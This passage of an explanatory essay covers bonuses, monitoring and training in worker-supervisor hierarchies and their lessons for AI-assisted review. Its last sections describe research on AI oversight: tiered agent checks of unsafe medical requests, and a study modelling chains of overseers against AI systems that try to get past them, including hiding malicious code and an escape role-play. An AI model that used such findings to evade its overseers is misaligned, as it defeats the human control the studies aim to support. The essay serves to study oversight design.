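Visits under the split scheme were no shorter than in the group without a bonus, and they covered more health topics. Mothers also had better care before and after birth, and fewer households reported a child with a fever. Deserranno and colleagues found no effect on diarrhoea, coughs or deaths among children under five, though the experiment was probably too short to affect deaths.

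The bonus rate was the same in all three groups, but the total cost differed. Paying only the supervisor produced about as many visits as paying only the worker, at less than half the cost, because workers who earned no bonus reported fewer of their visits, so fewer bonuses were paid. An organisation with complete records would not get that saving. In the researchers' model, splitting the bonus between worker and supervisor would still produce the most visits if workers reported all of them.

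### Why the split worked

The researchers attribute this to the worker's and supervisor's efforts being *complementary*, meaning that more of one makes the other more productive. A well-trained worker whom villagers trust can complete more visits in the same time, and training achieves more if the worker then makes many visits.

As a made-up example, suppose the number of visits equals the worker's effort multiplied by the supervisor's. Each starts at 1, and the bonus buys two more units of effort. Spending the whole bonus on one person gives three visits (3 × 1), while splitting it equally gives four (2 × 2).

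Two results fit this explanation. Supervisors accompanied workers on visits about as often when they received half the bonus as when they received all of it. For workers with less than about four years of experience, splitting the bonus had nearly twice the effect of giving it all to either the worker or the supervisor, but the split had only a slightly larger effect for more experienced workers, who probably needed less training.

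Supervisors who received the whole bonus could have split it with workers themselves, but only about a fifth did, and the amounts were tiny. When the researchers asked why, three quarters of supervisors said it was inappropriate to pay workers for more visits. Workers also couldn't be sure that a supervisor would keep a promise to share the bonus, according to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Pay for Performance Incentives for Healthcare Workers and Their Supervisors*. AI help may be easier to share than money, since a supervisor can forward what the tool has found. If so, it would matter less who receives the tool first.

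Before publishing the results, the researchers asked social scientists which scheme would work best. Just over half chose the worker-only bonus and about a quarter chose the split bonus. Only 3% chose the supervisor-only bonus, which did as well as the worker-only bonus.

### Would a split help with checking?

The Sierra Leone result is about motivation and the amount of work done, and the experiment did not count mistakes. A bonus can make people try harder, but an AI tool mostly changes what they can notice or how long a task takes.

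Deserranno and colleagues stress that workers' and supervisors' efforts were complementary because supervisors trained workers, and that this would probably not be so if supervisors only monitored them. In their model, the best split gives the worker 56% of the bonus. If the complementarity were 10% weaker, the worker's share would rise to about 80%.

Spending the whole budget at one level can even leave fewer errors than splitting it. Suppose again that a worker makes 100 errors and the reviewer misses 40% of them. If the whole budget can cut either the worker's errors or the reviewer's miss rate by 40%, 24 errors remain either way. If half the budget does half as much, splitting it evenly cuts each by 20% and leaves 25.6 errors. The split does slightly worse because a worker who makes fewer errors gives the reviewer fewer to catch.

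Splitting the budget is better if the first half achieves noticeably more than the second. If half the budget cut errors or misses by 25%, spending half at each level would leave 22.5 errors. This could easily happen with AI, since a basic tool might catch the obvious mistakes and an expensive one only a few more. But the calculation assumes that the two tools help with different errors, and two copies of the same tool would help with the same ones.

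A reviewer who also teaches is more like the supervisors in Sierra Leone. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians resolved many more of the AI's red warnings after managers and colleagues began to coach them. An organisation may therefore gain more from giving AI assistance to both workers and reviewers if its reviewers send work back with explanations than if they correct it themselves without explaining.

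### Who knows which workers to watch?

An organisation also has to decide which workers to include, and supervisors may know things about them that headquarters doesn't. In 2014, Paraguay's government began giving GPS phones to agricultural extension agents, who drive out to farms to give advice. The phones let supervisors see where the agents were and how long they stayed.

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, used the rollout to test what supervisors knew. In the larger offices, they asked each supervisor which half of the agents should get phones to increase effort the most. They then assigned the phones at random by office, regardless of the answers, so they could compare agents with and without phones both among those the supervisors had picked and among the rest.

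Without phones, 27% of farmers had received a visit in the past week. The phones raised this share by about six percentage points on average. The whole gain came from the agents whom supervisors had picked, for whom the share rose by about 12 points. For the other agents, it fell by 3.6 points, which could be chance. (The paper's text gives the increase for the picked agents as 15.4 points, but its results table shows that 15.4 is the difference between the two groups' changes.) The comparison covers only 94 agents in 33 offices, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

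The phones seem to have worked mainly by letting supervisors monitor agents. Agents with phones were more likely to say their supervisor knew where they were. Supervisors also had their own farmers to visit, and having a phone didn't lead them to make more visits.

Supervisors' choices were hard to explain from the agents' age, personality or other recorded traits. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that giving phones to 75% of agents would raise visits by 4.8 points if headquarters chose the agents at random and by 7.7 points if supervisors chose them. But headquarters could do as well without supervisors if it first ran a trial to learn which kinds of agent respond to monitoring. It could then raise visits by an estimated nine points by giving phones to 70% of agents. In both of the better schemes, some agents don't get a phone because the model predicts that monitoring would make them work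 less.

An organisation could use this design for AI by asking supervisors whose work an AI reviewer should check first, then assigning the checks at random and seeing whether the supervisors were right. They may well do worse than the supervisors in Paraguay, because it is probably easier to know who slacks off when nobody is watching than who makes errors that nobody has found.

### When training workers frees their managers

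Helping workers can indirectly help their overseers. *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations* (Espinosa and Stanton, 2022) studied a Colombian government agency with investigative and oversight duties. In 2018 the agency chose 63 of its 526 frontline workers by lottery for 120 hours of training, mostly in legal analysis, writing and the specifics of their jobs. An independent unit set weekly goals for everyone and scored how well each person met them.

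| Average share of goals met | Before the training | Several months after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained workers | 71.9% | 78.5% |
| Untrained workers | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| Managers | 70.8% | 73.0% |

The managers received no training, and their goals covered only their own tasks, such as planning investigations. They improved because trained workers asked them for help less often. Trained workers sent managers substantially fewer emails, and the managers who had been most closely connected to them improved the most. Trained workers also started helping their untrained colleagues, which further reduced the number of questions managers received.

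On a cautious estimate, the training accounts for about one point of the managers' 2.2-point gain. Because managers earn about twice as much as frontline workers and their tasks count for more in the researchers' model, even that one point makes up about 45% of the programme's total benefit. An evaluation of only the trained workers would have missed this share.

Earlier studies of hierarchies mostly compared firms as demand or communication technology changed. In those firms, the number of people each manager oversees usually changes too, so it is hard to tell whether managers are answering fewer questions or monitoring differently. The Colombian agency kept its structure and headcount the same, which makes it more convincing that its managers were answering fewer questions. But the lottery was only among workers, so the effect on managers is inferred from who emailed whom and is less certain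 than the effect on workers. The agency did not try training the managers instead.

An AI assistant might free managers' time in the same way by answering questions that workers would have asked them. Ide and Talamàs cite several studies, including one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues from 2025, in which AI helped the least knowledgeable workers most. Those workers presumably ask the most questions. If managers spent the freed time on review, a tool for workers could raise the reviewers' detection rate as well as lower the error rate.

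When a worker asks a manager a question, the manager may look at the case and notice something else wrong with it. If an AI assistant answers instead, the manager may never see the case or catch the problem. Workers who had learned more law could presumably answer more of their own questions correctly, but workers with an AI assistant may stop asking because its answers sound confident. An organisation that sees fewer questions after introducing such a tool should check a sample of the kinds of cases that used to prompt questions.

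### Putting the strongest model first

A chain of AI models is far easier to rearrange than a hospital or a ministry. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (*Tiered Agentic Oversight*, 2025) built one with three tiers, modelled on how nurses, doctors and specialists refer cases upwards. Agents in the first tier assess the risk in a medical request and can refer it to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides.

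The team removed agents tier by tier and tested the system on a set of unsafe or unethical medical requests. Safety fell most without the first tier and least without the third. But removing the first tier took out three agents, while removing the third took out only one, so the result is not strong evidence for investing in the lowest level.

Kim and colleagues avoided that problem in another test by giving every agent the same tier's role. The version with all first-tier roles did best and the one with all third-tier roles did worst, but none did as well as the full system.

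The study also varied which tiers used the stronger and weaker models. Putting the strongest model in the first tier and the weakest in the last was nearly as safe as using the strongest model in every tier. The reverse order was less safe.

In a simple chain of referrals, the first level might matter most because later levels see only the cases it passes on. Suppose the first level passes on 60% of the dangerous cases, and the top level handles 90% of those correctly. The chain then deals correctly with 54% of all dangerous cases. A perfect top level would raise that only to 60%, while a first level that passed on 80% would raise it to 72%. Breast screening has the same limit, since arbiters can't recall a woman whom nobody flagged. The limit doesn't apply where the second person looks at every case, as when a reviewer examines every benefit claim before payment.

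Putting the strongest model first reverses Garicano's arrangement, which saves the best people for the exceptions. That arrangement makes sense when expertise is tied to one person's time. A hospital that put its most senior doctors at the front desk, for example, would soon have none free for the difficult cases. A company can run many copies of its best AI model at once, so the main constraint is cost. Using weaker models at the higher tiers would probably save only a modest amount, because the first tier handles most of the cases.

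The experiment also can't show whether to help workers or overseers, because every tier in it is an overseer. The agents are AI models playing nurses and specialists, so they don't get tired, and a junior agent has no career to protect when it challenges a senior one. In a separate test with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's accuracy on triage decisions from 40% to 60%. This supports including people but doesn't show which tier they should join.

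### How many levels of oversight?

Some AI safety researchers hope to supervise very capable AI with a series of models, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps such a series should have.

They treat each step as a game between an overseer and an AI that is trying to get past it, and give both players Elo ratings like those in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

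chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. With more steps, each overseer faces an opponent only slightly more capable than itself and is more likely to win. But every step has to succeed, because an AI that got past its overseer can't be trusted to check the next one.

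Suppose the task favours overseers, so that they have a 600-point lead against an equally capable opponent. Suppose also that the AI at the top of the ladder is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that every point of general capability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides. The formula then gives:

| Number of steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning every step |
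|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% |
| 20 | 96% | 46% |

Four steps are best here. If the task gives neither side an advantage at equal capability, one step is best, because no overseer on the ladder has a 50% chance of winning. With a gap of 400 points, one step would succeed about 9% of the time and two steps about 6%.

To estimate realistic ratings, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games: one where the overseer looked for hidden malicious behaviour in a program, one where it judged a debate, the party game Mafia, and a role-play about an AI trying to escape from a company. Using more capable models on both sides tended to help the overseer in three of the games. In the code game it helped the attacker, mainly because stronger models were better at writing malicious code that still worked, but no better at hiding it.

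The researchers then worked out the best ladder for each game. When the AI at the top was 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, where a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. They played only single steps and calculated the chances for whole ladders by assuming the steps don't affect one another. If the models share blind spots, the true chances could be quite different.

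The result doesn't carry over to an ordinary chain of checks, because a ladder fails if any one step fails, whereas an error escapes an ordinary chain only if every check misses it. The ladder model also leaves out the false alarms, delay and cost that come with extra levels of review. Engels and colleagues didn't test any people, so their ratings can't show how much AI would help a human overseer.
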